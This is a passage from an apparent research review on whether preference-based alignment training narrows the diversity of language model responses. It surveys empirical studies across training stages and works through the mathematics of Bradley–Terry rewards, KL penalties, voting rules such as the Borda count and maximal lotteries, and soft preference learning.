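The second task asked which of two animals or American politicians was more like a third, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A clustering method estimated the probability that a population held more than one concept of each animal or politician. Among people, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Alignment lowered the probability for models by about 0.08, and only a few of the non-aligned models reached the human level. Unlike people, the models did not show more diversity about politicians than about animals.

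Two simulated people disagreed at least as often as two real people, but the simulated people's disagreements rarely formed distinct groups. Most of the models' variation was noise, so counting only disagreements would have made them seem as diverse as people.

In four of the study's five model pairs, the non-aligned model had already learned to follow instructions. The fifth pair was meant to compare the base version of Llama 2 with its chat version, but the researchers left the base model out of both tasks because it gave so many invalid answers. Although the study is often cited as a comparison of base and aligned models, its results therefore show what preference-based training adds after instruction tuning. They don't show how diverse a base model is, or whether it is narrower than people.

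Two further features of the design limit the conclusion. In the pairs that remained, the aligned models had all learned from AI feedback, so the comparison provides little evidence about human judgements. The two aligned models called Zephyr shared base models with the instruction-tuned models they were paired with, but their developers fine-tuned those base models separately rather than training the instruction-tuned models further. Different demonstrations could therefore explain part of the difference.

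### Was the lost variety useful?

Lake and colleagues present the main argument that alignment removes little of value. They gave 434 short questions on disputed topics and 50 open-ended requests to the base model Llama 2 7B and its chat version, and collected five responses to each. The chat model's responses were more alike. On the disputed topics, the word overlap between two responses rose from 0.17 to 0.36. But the responses were also about eleven times as long, and GPT-4 rated their helpfulness at 4.78 out of 5, compared with 2.21 for the base model.

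To test whether alignment had removed useful information, Lake and colleagues compared the chat model's response to each open-ended request with five responses from the base model. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base response was and how fully the chat response covered its information. The helpful base responses tended to contain what the chat response already said, and those with new information tended to be unhelpful. If alignment had suppressed good ideas, many base responses would have been helpful but poorly covered.

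This is good evidence that a fall in variety between responses can overstate the loss of information, but the method is less good at detecting rare ideas. Five responses at a temperature of 0.5 will mostly contain the base model's most common suggestions. The helpfulness rating also applies to the whole response, so the loss of one good idea from a rambling response would look harmless.

Lake and colleagues also prompted the base model to imitate the chat model, giving it example responses and a summary of what the chat model had said. The base model's responses were about as similar to the chat model's as two of the chat model's responses are to each other. Like the experiment with single words, this suggests that alignment selects among responses a base model can already write. However, the summary contained much of the content, so the result doesn't show that a base model would often write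 such responses without such a prompt.

#### Values and disputed questions

The test only partly covers value-laden questions. The 50 open-ended requests were for things like information, suggestions and advice. The disputed questions could all be answered yes or no, and some were about facts, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. GPT-4 sorted the responses to the disputed questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's responses took one side, while the chat model presented both sides much more often. The chat model also took the same stance more consistently across its five responses. Lake and colleagues say they did not study subjective questions related to identity, and they warn against taking their results as evidence that models handle diverse viewpoints well in general.

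Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested the quality-control explanation on tasks with checkable answers. They used versions of OLMo 3 7B from different stages of training and collected 16 responses to each prompt. They measured diversity among all the responses and among only the correct ones. If alignment merely removed mistakes, the correct responses would be as varied as before.

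The result depended on the task. The share of the lost diversity that remained when they looked only at correct responses was:

| Task | Loss that removing mistakes does not explain |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| Simple programming problems (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming problems (HumanEval) | under 10% |

Lake and colleagues' explanation therefore accounts for nearly all of the loss on one programming benchmark but little of it on instruction-following. Even the lowest figure may understate the narrowing. Karouzos and colleagues also compared the structure of correct programs and describe a finished model's solutions as homogeneous and the base model's as diverse, although their figures for the two come from different benchmarks.

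This method needs an answer key, so it can't settle the question for values or creative writing. On prompts from PRISM, many of which concern values and controversial topics, one line of OLMo 3 models lost 78% of its diversity, among the steepest losses on any task. But when the researchers used a program to check the responses for contradictions, they still contradicted one another more often than not. The responses may have expressed several positions in similar language, or they may have been incoherent. In a second line of OLMo 3 models, contradictions no longer dominated, which suggests that positions narrowed along with wording.

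Creative writing shows the trade-off most clearly. Out of 16 responses, the effective number of distinct stories was 6.9 for the base model and about 2.6 for the finished models. An AI judge preferred the finished models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. After training, the stories used more varied phrases but became more alike in meaning, so counting distinct phrases would have wrongly suggested that diversity had increased.

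### Balanced answers to political prompts

A similar shift towards presenting both sides appears in politics. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 84 unfinished sentences. Most were about contested issues, history or science, but some had nothing to do with politics, such as one about cooking steak. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" by calling the policy a disaster, while the Instruct model described the proposal neutrally.

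Tam also scored each prompt by where it fell along a direction in the Instruct model's internal activations that separates Republican from Democratic text. She had found this direction in earlier work, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress.

| | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |

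The spread fell by more than two-thirds from the base model to the Instruct model. One prompt, about the conservative Heritage Foundation, has a disproportionate effect on the base model's figure. If that prompt were excluded, the base model's standard deviation would be about 0.20, still nearly three times that of the Instruct model.

The spread is across 84 different prompts, so this is a different kind of narrowing from the one measured in repeated responses. A model could treat every topic in the same even-handed way and still vary a great deal when asked about one topic repeatedly. The direction was also fitted to the Instruct model, and Tam cautions that the base model's scores can't be read as partisan positions. The example responses are easier to interpret and show a change from taking sides to listing perspectives.

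Tam argues more broadly that alignment leaves the partisan structure in place but disconnects it from the output. She tested this by pushing the activations along directions linked to particular kinds of political rhetoric. The base model's text became dismissive or progressive to match, while the Instruct model's stayed balanced. She adds that the scores shifted by the same amount in both models, but that would be true of any two models, because the shift depends only on the direction and how hard she pushed.

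The earlier work gives better evidence that the structure survives, because the direction separated the two parties' tweets well in the Instruct model. Pushing along the full direction could also reverse the stance of the model's text. This supports the view that neutrality is a default an intervention can undo, but fits poorly with the claim that training severed the connection. The connection seems weaker, or limited to certain directions.

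Meta trained the model with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and rejection sampling, which keeps only the best of several responses for further training. It used no reinforcement learning, although some accounts describe the neutrality as an effect of RLHF. Tam compared only the first and last versions of one fairly small model, so her results can't show which of these steps produced it.

### Which stage narrows responses most?

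Two studies measured the range of responses at separate stages of training. Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor on a story-writing task for two OLMo 2 models and an open training pipeline from the RLHFlow and OpenRLHF projects. Karouzos and colleagues measured how dissimilar the embeddings of responses were, averaged over 15 tasks, for two lines of OLMo 3 models, one trained to reason before answering (Think) and one trained to answer directly (Instruct).

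| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference-based training | Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −42.3% | −20.5% | not measured |
| OLMo 2 13B | −14.9% | −25.6% | not measured |
| RLHFlow pipeline | −42% | −4% | not measured |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −62% | −4% | +4% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss in branching factor in four of the five cases. The exception is OLMo 2 13B, where DPO caused a larger loss. For both OLMo 2 models, the ranking of the stages is the same whether the loss from DPO is measured as a share of the base model's branching factor or of the branching factor that remained after fine-tuning.

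The RLHFlow pipeline also includes PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm traditionally used in RLHF, which allows a comparison with DPO. After fine-tuning had cut the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, PPO and DPO each reduced it to 2.17. In this case, at least, training against a reward model narrowed responses no more than DPO did. A version of DPO that repeatedly collected new comparisons on the model's latest responses reduced the branching factor less.

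Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, use a different kind of measure as a check. A separate base model processes ten responses to the same prompt, and the score depends on how improbable the last one is given the others. The score also accounts for how plausible each response is alone, so that gibberish doesn't count as diversity. On OLMo 2 7B, the score fell at every stage of training, from supervised fine-tuning through DPO to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

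A drop in this score could mean that each response is more conventional, even if the responses don't repeat one another. The researchers also stopped every response after 100 tokens, which would often cut off a long list of alternatives, where Lake and colleagues would expect to find the missing variety.

#### Why supervised fine-tuning may get too much of the blame

The first stage of training has the most variety to remove, so if preference-based training came before fine-tuning, it might cause much of the loss that fine-tuning causes now. Karouzos and colleagues make a similar point about the Think models, which lost so much diversity in fine-tuning that DPO had little left to remove. Running the stages in a different order would help separate the effect of each method from the effect of its place in the sequence.

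Six of the OLMo 3 models skipped the other two stages and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. They kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, so a training stage does not cause a large loss just by coming first. This is only a partial test, because these models also improved much less. They solved 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for the finished Think model, and their stories were no better than the base model's. Some of their diversity may have survived because the training changed so little outside the tasks it rewarded.

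The same stage can narrow responses sharply on particular tasks. For the Instruct models, it removed a further 37% of the base model's diversity on those mathematics problems, although the average loss over all 15 tasks was 5%. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) notes that most research on how this kind of training affects diversity is about mathematical reasoning. Those results may not apply to advice or fiction, where no program can check the answer.

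The effect of supervised fine-tuning on diversity seems to depend heavily on the demonstrations. The Think models learned from about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models. The Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from a broader set of sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the choice of data largely determines when diversity disappears. However, both lines ended at a similar level of diversity, so the broader data mostly delayed the loss. The two lines also differ in more than their data, so the comparison suggests that data matters but doesn't isolate its effect.

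Training on examples can increase variety. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) compared rejection fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitating its own successful solutions, with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that favours responses scoring above the average of their group. Each method was run three times on the same mathematics problems. Rejection fine-tuning increased diversity in every run, while GRPO reduced it. However, each problem has only one correct answer, so a fall in the number of different answers can simply mean that the model made fewer mistakes.

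A large share of the narrowing occurs during supervised fine-tuning, which imitates demonstrations and doesn't combine anyone's preferences. This is evidence against preference aggregation as the main direct cause. Preference aggregation could still have an indirect effect, because the demonstrations for the OLMo 3 models came from systems such as GPT-4, which had already been through preference-based training. If that training narrowed GPT-4's responses, a model fine-tuned on them would inherit the narrowing before its own preference-based training began. Comparing models fine-tuned on human demonstrations with models fine-tuned on demonstrations from aligned chatbots would show how much of the narrowing is inherited.

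## What would combining many people's preferences into one reward predict?

If preference aggregation narrows responses, the mathematics of training should explain how. The simplest version of the theory predicts that a model exaggerates whatever most raters prefer, and gives a formula for how much.

### From votes to responses

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that also underlies chess ratings. It gives each response a reward r and assumes that a rater's choice between two responses depends only on the difference between their rewards:

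P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards give an even chance, and a lead of 1 gives A about a 73% chance. Developers choose the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable. If a share p of raters prefers A, and there are enough votes, the formula has to return p. Solving it for the difference in rewards gives:

r(A) − r(B) = log(p/(1 − p))

When six of ten raters prefer A, the difference in reward is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The other four affect the reward only by making this difference smaller than if all ten had preferred A.

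Developers then train the language model to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If π_ref is the starting model's distribution over responses, the best possible distribution under this objective is:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Each response keeps its starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. For two responses, putting in the fitted difference gives:

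odds of A after training = odds of A before training × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

The table shows how often a model would give response A if it started with equal odds.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The model's odds match the raters' odds when β = 1. When β = 0.1, training raises the raters' odds to the tenth power, so 1.5 to 1 becomes about 58 to 1.

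Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state this result as Proposition 3.1, π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β). The formula is the same because the other response's reference probability is multiplied by (1 − p)^(1/β). They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The result also applies to DPO, which has the same optimum.

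With more than two responses, p becomes the share of people who like a response best, if the Bradley–Terry model fits their preferences. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on reducing income inequality in which 55% favour a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. A model that started out equally likely to recommend each option would, with β = 0.1, end up recommending the minimum wage more than 99.99% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this effect preference collapse.

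Disagreement among raters weakens the narrowing, because a divided vote produces a smaller reward gap than a unanimous one, and so a less repetitive model. The effect specific to aggregation is that the model favours the popular response more often than the raters do. With β = 0.1, this difference is largest for majorities of around 60%, where it reaches about 38 percentage points.

These figures assume plenty of votes, a reward model flexible enough to fit them, and training that reaches the optimum. If the reward model wrongly scores one of two equally good responses 0.2 higher, the effect is the same as a 55% majority. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training would make a model choose one of two synonyms nearly every time, even if people hardly care which. Their formula implies this only if the votes or the fitted rewards lean slightly one way, or if the starting model already does.

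### Is the penalty to blame?

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. The penalty combines two terms, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) also shows:

−β · KL(π‖π_ref) = β · H(π) + β · Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

H(π) is the entropy of the model's responses, so the first term favours variety. The second favours responses that are likely under the starting model. Matching the raters' shares requires an entropy weight of 1, which is 10 to 100 times the usual setting. But β controls both terms, so raising it to 1 would also hold the model much closer to its starting point. Slocum and colleagues therefore propose giving entropy its own weight, α.

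*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and holds that the penalty counteracts collapse. This seems the better explanation, because without any penalty the optimum is to give the highest-scoring response every time, however small its lead. At the usual settings, the penalty reduces this narrowing only slightly.

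*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* goes further and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, because every response the starting model can produce keeps some probability. This is true but helps a minority little in practice. With an 80% majority, β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, the less popular response would appear about once in a million runs.

It isn't obvious that a model should match the raters' shares. If 5% of raters carelessly choose an answer with an arithmetic mistake, a model that matched them would make the mistake 5% of the time. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that exaggerating the majority somewhat can filter out such errors. In HH-RLHF, the dataset they use, raters disagree on 37% of comparisons, and much of this disagreement is thought to be noise.

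The formula treats a careless vote the same as a minority's considered opinion. It also gives the same result for a single rater who wavers and picks A six times out of ten. Amplification therefore doesn't require a diverse population, only choices that aren't perfectly consistent.

### Questions that divide people evenly

The theory's most distinctive prediction is that when p is exactly 0.5, training leaves the odds of the two responses unchanged, because they get equal rewards. A model that started undecided should therefore stay undecided. The prediction is the same whether everyone is indifferent or two equal camps have strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per person is not enough to distinguish these populations.

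The models in Taubenfeld and colleagues' STAR study answered consistently on dilemmas where ten people split evenly, with over 91% agreement within a model and over 83% between models. Preference aggregation could still be the cause in several ways, even though this agreement looks like evidence against it.

One possible explanation is that the public isn't exactly evenly split. If a model starts from equal odds, a majority of about 56% would be enough to produce 91% agreement within the model at β = 0.1, as would a majority of under 51% at β = 0.01. A vote of ten people cannot rule out majorities this small.

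Slight majorities among raters explain a model's agreement with itself more easily than its agreement with other companies' models. If chance decided which way each company's raters leaned, each model would be consistent, but different models would often disagree. Ten such models would agree about 62% of the time, the same as ten coin tosses. Agreement of 83% requires most companies' training data to lean the same way.

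A 56% majority among the public could produce this shared lean, but each company would need nearly 200 independent votes on a prompt to have a 95% chance that most of them match the public majority. Few individual prompts get that many, although a reward model can also learn from similar prompts. For example, thousands of judgements about quarrels with friends, neighbours and colleagues could reveal a slight preference for keeping the peace.

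The people who supplied the training data may also have agreed more than STAR's raters did. If 80% of a company's raters preferred tactful advice, the formula would predict tactful advice nearly every time, whatever the wider public thought. Companies that recruited similar raters or gave them similar instructions would then have similar models.

The way votes are recorded also matters. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, note that usually only one person judges each comparison. The recorded share for that pair is then 100% or 0%, even if the public is evenly divided. If a reward model fitted each label exactly, one person's choice would decide the model's advice. Halpern and colleagues add that when developers collect several votes, they often keep only the majority's choice. A 55% majority is then recorded the same way as a unanimous one, and training exaggerates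 it even more than the table suggests.

Finally, the starting model may already have a strong preference. If it recommends one action 91% of the time, an evenly split vote leaves it at 91%. If supervised fine-tuning produced that preference, the theory would be consistent with the result, but preference aggregation would have caused none of the narrowing.

How the gap between people's choices and the trained model's varies across dilemmas also offers a weak test. If the starting model is undecided and β = 0.1, the gap should be zero on evenly divided questions and largest at majorities of around 60%. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that the gap was largest where people were most evenly divided, and for many models it was close to 50 points, the maximum possible there. This counts somewhat against that version of the theory. However, estimating how divided people are from ten votes would blur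 the predicted dip at 50%, and at β = 0.01 the dip would be too narrow to see.

A better test would use the same model before and after preference-based training, along with votes from the people whose judgements trained it. Taking logarithms of the odds formula gives:

change in log odds = (1/β) × log(p/(1 − p))

If a researcher plotted the change in the model's log odds against the log odds of the raters' votes, the points should fall on a line through the origin, with a slope of 10 when β = 0.1. A substantial shift on questions where the raters were evenly split would need another explanation. STAR can't be used for this test because it covers only finished models and has different raters. Training a model on the dataset of Zhang and colleagues could come closer to the test, since many of its prompts have judgements from several people.

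### What social choice theory adds

With three or more possible responses, preference aggregation can fail in ways that don't arise with two. Social choice theory describes several of these failures, but most concern which response wins rather than how much responses vary.

The best-known result is Arrow's impossibility theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. It concerns rules that turn individual rankings of at least three options into a group ranking. No rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

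- It produces a consistent ranking from any set of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single person always determines the result.

The theorem implies that any way of ranking responses by a single reward requires a trade-off. But it does not predict compression, because it doesn't limit how often a model gives its second- or third-ranked response.

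#### The Borda count

Standard reward learning violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Halpern and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, fitted rewards rank responses in the same order as the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule that gives an option one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. At the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins in pairwise comparisons must equal its actual number. The predicted number rises with the response's reward, so responses that win more comparisons get higher rewards.

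*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. If a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins, although three of the five people rank blue first. Without green, blue would win by three votes to two.

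If every pair is compared equally often, fitting Bradley–Terry rewards to these rankings gives red a reward about 0.31 higher than blue's. With β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, a model would answer red about 95% of the time. Without green, it would answer blue about 98% of the time. Adding green, which nobody ranks first, changes the model's usual answer from blue to red, but its responses are almost equally narrow in both cases.

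Everyone ranks green directly below red, so green could stand for a slightly worse paraphrase of the same response. An idea can therefore gain an advantage from having more paraphrases among the candidates rather than more supporters. Halpern and colleagues warn about this because language models write the candidate responses that people judge, and they tend to write many versions of the same idea. The advantage could increase compression if it is largest for the ideas that models already repeat most, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee this.

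Halpern and colleagues also describe a classic criticism of the Borda count, that it favours bland options most people find acceptable over distinctive ones that some love and others hate. This could make models converge, because two companies whose raters have different favourites might both end up rewarding the same inoffensive compromise. The same bias could explain why aligned models tend to present both sides of political questions, but so could an instruction to be neutral.

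The link to the Borda count may be weaker in practice. Xiao and colleagues show that when each comparison has only one label, the reward model gives its highest score to any response that beats all the others in the recorded comparisons. Keeping only the majority's choice for each pair has the same effect. In the colour example, blue would then win with or without green.

#### Majority cycles

Sometimes no option beats all the others in a majority vote. Suppose a user asks how to deal with burnout, and the possible answers are to resign, take leave or talk to a manager. A third of raters rank them in that order, a third prefer leave, then the manager, then resigning, and a third prefer the manager, then resigning, then leave. Two-thirds prefer resigning to leave, two-thirds prefer leave to the manager, and two-thirds prefer the manager to resigning. This is a Condorcet cycle. No set of rewards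 can represent these majority preferences, because resigning would need a higher reward than leave, leave a higher reward than the manager, and the manager a higher reward than resigning.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025) proves that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences only when there are no such cycles. It also shows that with at least three raters, the probability of a cycle quickly approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. The second result assumes that people's rankings contain a particular kind of randomness. Real raters may agree more, but a prompt has so many possible responses that some cycles seem likely, perhaps mostly among responses of similar quality.

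A perfectly balanced cycle of preferences would not narrow the model's responses. Each answer wins two-thirds of the time against one alternative and one-third of the time against the other, so all three get the same reward and the model stays at its starting point. In practice, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues note, randomness in training would probably give one answer a slightly higher reward. Which answer gets it is arbitrary, but maximising reward would make the model repeat that answer. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, a lead of 0.2 would raise its share of responses from a third to 79%.

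#### Choosing a mixture of responses

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the single reward with a voting rule called a maximal lottery. The rule assigns each response a probability, chosen so that no other set of probabilities would win against them on average in head-to-head votes. In the burnout example, each answer gets a probability of one-third. A training method called Nash learning from human feedback approximates this rule by training a model to write responses that people prefer to those from other models or copies of itself.

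A maximal lottery varies its responses only when the majority's preferences form a cycle or tie. If one response beats every other, it gets all the probability, even if it wins by a single vote. Always choosing the response the majority prefers produces less variety than standard training with β = 0.1, as the colour example shows.

| Method | Most common answer | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
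| Matching people's first choices | Blue | 60% |
| Fitted reward with green excluded, β = 0.1 | Blue | 98% |
| Fitted reward with green included, β = 0.1 | Red | 95% |
| Maximal lottery | Blue | 100% |

A maximal lottery therefore corrects the choice of colour but not the lack of variety. Liu and colleagues are more optimistic about diversity, because in their model of random rankings, the chance that one response beats all the others approaches zero as the number of responses grows. With three raters, this chance falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of responses. Whether Nash learning preserves minority views then depends on how often real preferences form cycles. When there are only two responses, Nash learning does not protect a stable minority of 45%.

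#### Satisfaction and variety

Votes also leave out how strongly people feel. Suppose six people rate response A at 0.6 and response B at 0.5, while four rate A at 0 and B at 1. A wins the vote six to four, but its average rating is 0.36 and B's is 0.70. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang study this kind of loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. An alignment method's distortion is the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average satisfaction the method delivers, in the worst case.

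Their analysis assumes that people choose more reliably when they feel more strongly, and a parameter η (β in their paper) sets how reliable they are. Nash learning has a distortion of about η/2, the best possible guarantee. RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at least about η even without a KL penalty. With the penalty, their distortion can grow exponentially with η or have no upper limit, depending on how developers choose the pairs of responses to compare.

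High distortion means that a method can serve people badly, but distortion is a poor measure of variety. A model that always gave the response with the highest average rating would have no variety, yet its distortion would be 1, the best possible. Distortion could also be high for a model with varied responses if most of them were unpopular.

### Does a single reward mean a single axis of behaviour?

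Training reduces each response to one number, which ranks the responses to a given prompt and can reward a different quality on each prompt. A single reward model might give higher scores for brevity in recipes, warmth in replies to grieving people and cited sources in medical answers. Using a single number therefore doesn't require models to vary along one dimension, and a model that writes shorter recipes need not be warmer as well.

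The inference does hold in one special case. Suppose three companies start from the same model and use the same reward model, but choose different values of β. For each prompt, training changes a model's log odds of giving one response over another by the difference in their rewards, divided by β. The table uses reward differences of 0.2 for a short recipe over a long one, 0.4 for a warm reply over a factual one, and 0.1 for a medical answer with sources over one without.

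| Model | Short recipe | Warm reply | Cited sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| β = 0.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| β = 0.05 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

Each row is a multiple of the others, so the models differ along only one axis, the strength of their training, even though the three qualities are unrelated. Companies that share a reward model could therefore produce something like the general factor that Petrova and Burden found, but so could differences in overall effort on safety that have nothing to do with preference aggregation.

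The result changes if each company fits a reward to its own raters. Suppose the first company's raters care only about brevity, the second's only about warmth and the third's only about sources. With β = 0.1 and a reward difference of 0.4 for the quality they care about, the changes are:

| Company's raters reward | Short recipe | Warm reply | Cited sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 4 | 0 | 0 |
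| Warmth | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Sources | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Describing the differences between these models takes two axes, the most possible for three models. With more companies and more qualities, the number of axes could keep growing, even though every company uses a single reward for each response.

Low dimensionality therefore needs an extra premise when companies use different rewards. One version is that raters reward the same few qualities everywhere, though perhaps by different amounts. If every reward is a weighted sum of K qualities, the reward difference between two responses to prompt j, under company i's reward model, is:

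gᵢ(j) = wᵢ₁f₁(j) + wᵢ₂f₂(j) + … + wᵢ_K f_K(j)

Here f₁(j) is how much the two responses differ in the first quality, such as warmth, and wᵢ₁ is how much company i's raters value that quality. Preference-based training can then move the models' log odds along at most K axes. If K is 2 or 3, the changes will be low-dimensional across any number of prompts. If raters reward hundreds of qualities, or different ones on different prompts, the formula sets no useful limit.

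Halpern and colleagues describe one reason why unrelated behaviours might change together. A reward model scores every prompt and response with the same parameters, so fitting one set of comparisons can change its scores for others. They cite a theorem showing that a reward built from a fixed set of features can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every rater agrees which is better. For example, if raters usually favour longer answers, a simple reward model might score a longer answer higher even where everyone wants a short one. A reward model with few features could therefore make behaviour more uniform than the raters' preferences are, but large models can represent many more features.

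Some methods for personalising rewards assume that people's preferences differ along only a few dimensions. They describe each user with a few numbers, such as weights on a common set of reward components, which developers can estimate from a handful of the user's choices. Halpern and colleagues explain that developers do this because they have too little data to train a separate model for every user. The assumption's convenience isn't evidence that it is true.

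Even if they do, the limit applies only to the changes that preference-based training makes. A finished model's log odds are its starting log odds plus those changes, so models that started out different in many ways can remain so. A small β makes the changes large compared with the starting differences, so the shared axes would account for more of the variation, but the other differences would remain.

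## Does changing how preferences are combined change the range of responses?

If preference aggregation narrows the range of responses, combining the same preferences differently should change that range. An ideal experiment would train several copies of one model on the same people's judgements, combined by a different method for each copy, and then sample each copy many times.

Four experiments partly test whether changing how preferences are combined changes the range of responses. Slocum and colleagues changed how much weight training gives to variety, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues changed the voting rule. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, changed the raters, the rating scale and the handling of disagreement. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference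 Averaging*, replaced one reward model with three. Only Slocum and colleagues and Maura-Rivero and colleagues measured the range of responses.

| Experiment | Source of the preferences | What the researchers trained | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues | Existing preference datasets | Two versions of Mistral 7B | Variety and quality of repeated responses |
| Maura-Rivero and colleagues | Invented populations | Gemma 2 2B | How often the model names each of three colours |
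| Ali and colleagues | 1,095 people | Seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters | Average toxicity and emotional awareness |
| Gopinadh and colleagues | 60 simulated raters | Reward models only | How well the rewards predict each group's choices |

### Giving variety its own weight

Slocum and colleagues call their method of giving entropy its own weight, α, soft preference learning (SPL). When a share p of raters prefers the first of two responses, the best possible result is:

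log odds after training = (β/α) × log odds before + (1/α) × log(p/(1 − p))

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary DPO. Setting α to 1 makes the model's odds match the raters' votes, apart from a small bias towards its starting preferences.

The researchers trained Mistral 7B Instruct, a small model that could already follow instructions, on comparisons from HH-RLHF. They kept β at 0.1 and tried values of α from 0.1 to 1.1. They then sampled 16 responses to each of 500 new prompts. They measured variety by the distance between the responses' embeddings, and by using GPT-4o mini to judge how much the responses disagreed and how much their content differed.

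Raising α generally increased variety but eventually lowered quality. Raising the sampling temperature involves the same trade-off, so the researchers compared the two approaches. They used three measures of quality, including the win rate against an older GPT-4 model on a benchmark of mostly technical requests. SPL gave a better trade-off than a higher temperature for all nine combinations of a variety measure and a quality measure. When the higher-temperature model also used filters such as top-p and min-p, SPL still gave a better trade-off for six of the nine.

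For example, when asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, the DPO model often reused the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship. SPL with α at 0.2 varied both more. Raising the DPO model's temperature to 1.4 also added variety, but the stories began to fill with non-words and stray code.

The best results came from values of α between those for DPO and proportional representation. Quality was already falling when α was high enough for the model to match the raters' votes. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the data may be the cause.

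The part of the study most relevant to conflicting values used 60 statements from the Political Compass test, an online quiz. Each model wrote 32 responses to every statement, and GPT-4o mini scored them from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". SPL's stances varied more than ordinary DPO's, and about as much as those of DPO at a temperature of 1.4. But some of the high-temperature spread may be meaningless, since one response that was mostly gibberish was scored as "strongly agree". The researchers also didn't compare the models' stances with a survey of people, so the result doesn't show that the wider range of views is more representative.

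#### Does this show what removed the variety?

SPL can restore variety in responses regardless of what reduced it, because its formula shrinks both the model's starting preferences and the effect of the votes. This table gives the predicted share of the more common response when β = 0.1.

| | α = 0.1 (DPO) | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of raters prefer it, and the model starts undecided | 98% | 88% | 60% |
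| Raters split evenly, and the model starts at 91% | 91% | 76% | 56% |

In the first row, preference-based training narrows the responses and SPL reduces that narrowing. In the second, the responses had already narrowed before that training began, perhaps because of supervised fine-tuning, but SPL still widens them. SPL adds variety in both rows, so we can't tell from the added variety which row describes a real model.

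The study's mathematics experiment illustrates the problem. The researchers followed the recipe for the Zephyr models, whose preference labels came from an AI system rather than a group of people. SPL produced 17% more distinct solutions than DPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 10% more on the harder MATH set. SPL therefore increased variety without directly combining human preferences, on problems where people's values hardly matter.

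The extra variety helped when the model had many attempts. Given 128 attempts at each of the hardest GSM8K problems, the best SPL model found a correct answer 58% of the time, compared with 49% for DPO. With a single attempt at problems of medium difficulty, it was correct 6% of the time, compared with 9% for DPO. When both methods used min-p sampling, SPL's advantage on hard problems became inconsistent, with DPO doing best on GSM8K and SPL on MATH.

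A stronger test of the aggregation theory would check whether SPL changes responses more on prompts where a clear majority of raters preferred one response than on prompts where raters split evenly, after accounting for the model's starting preferences. The test would need several independent judgements of the same pair of responses, so HH-RLHF would be a poor dataset for it.

### Changing the voting rule

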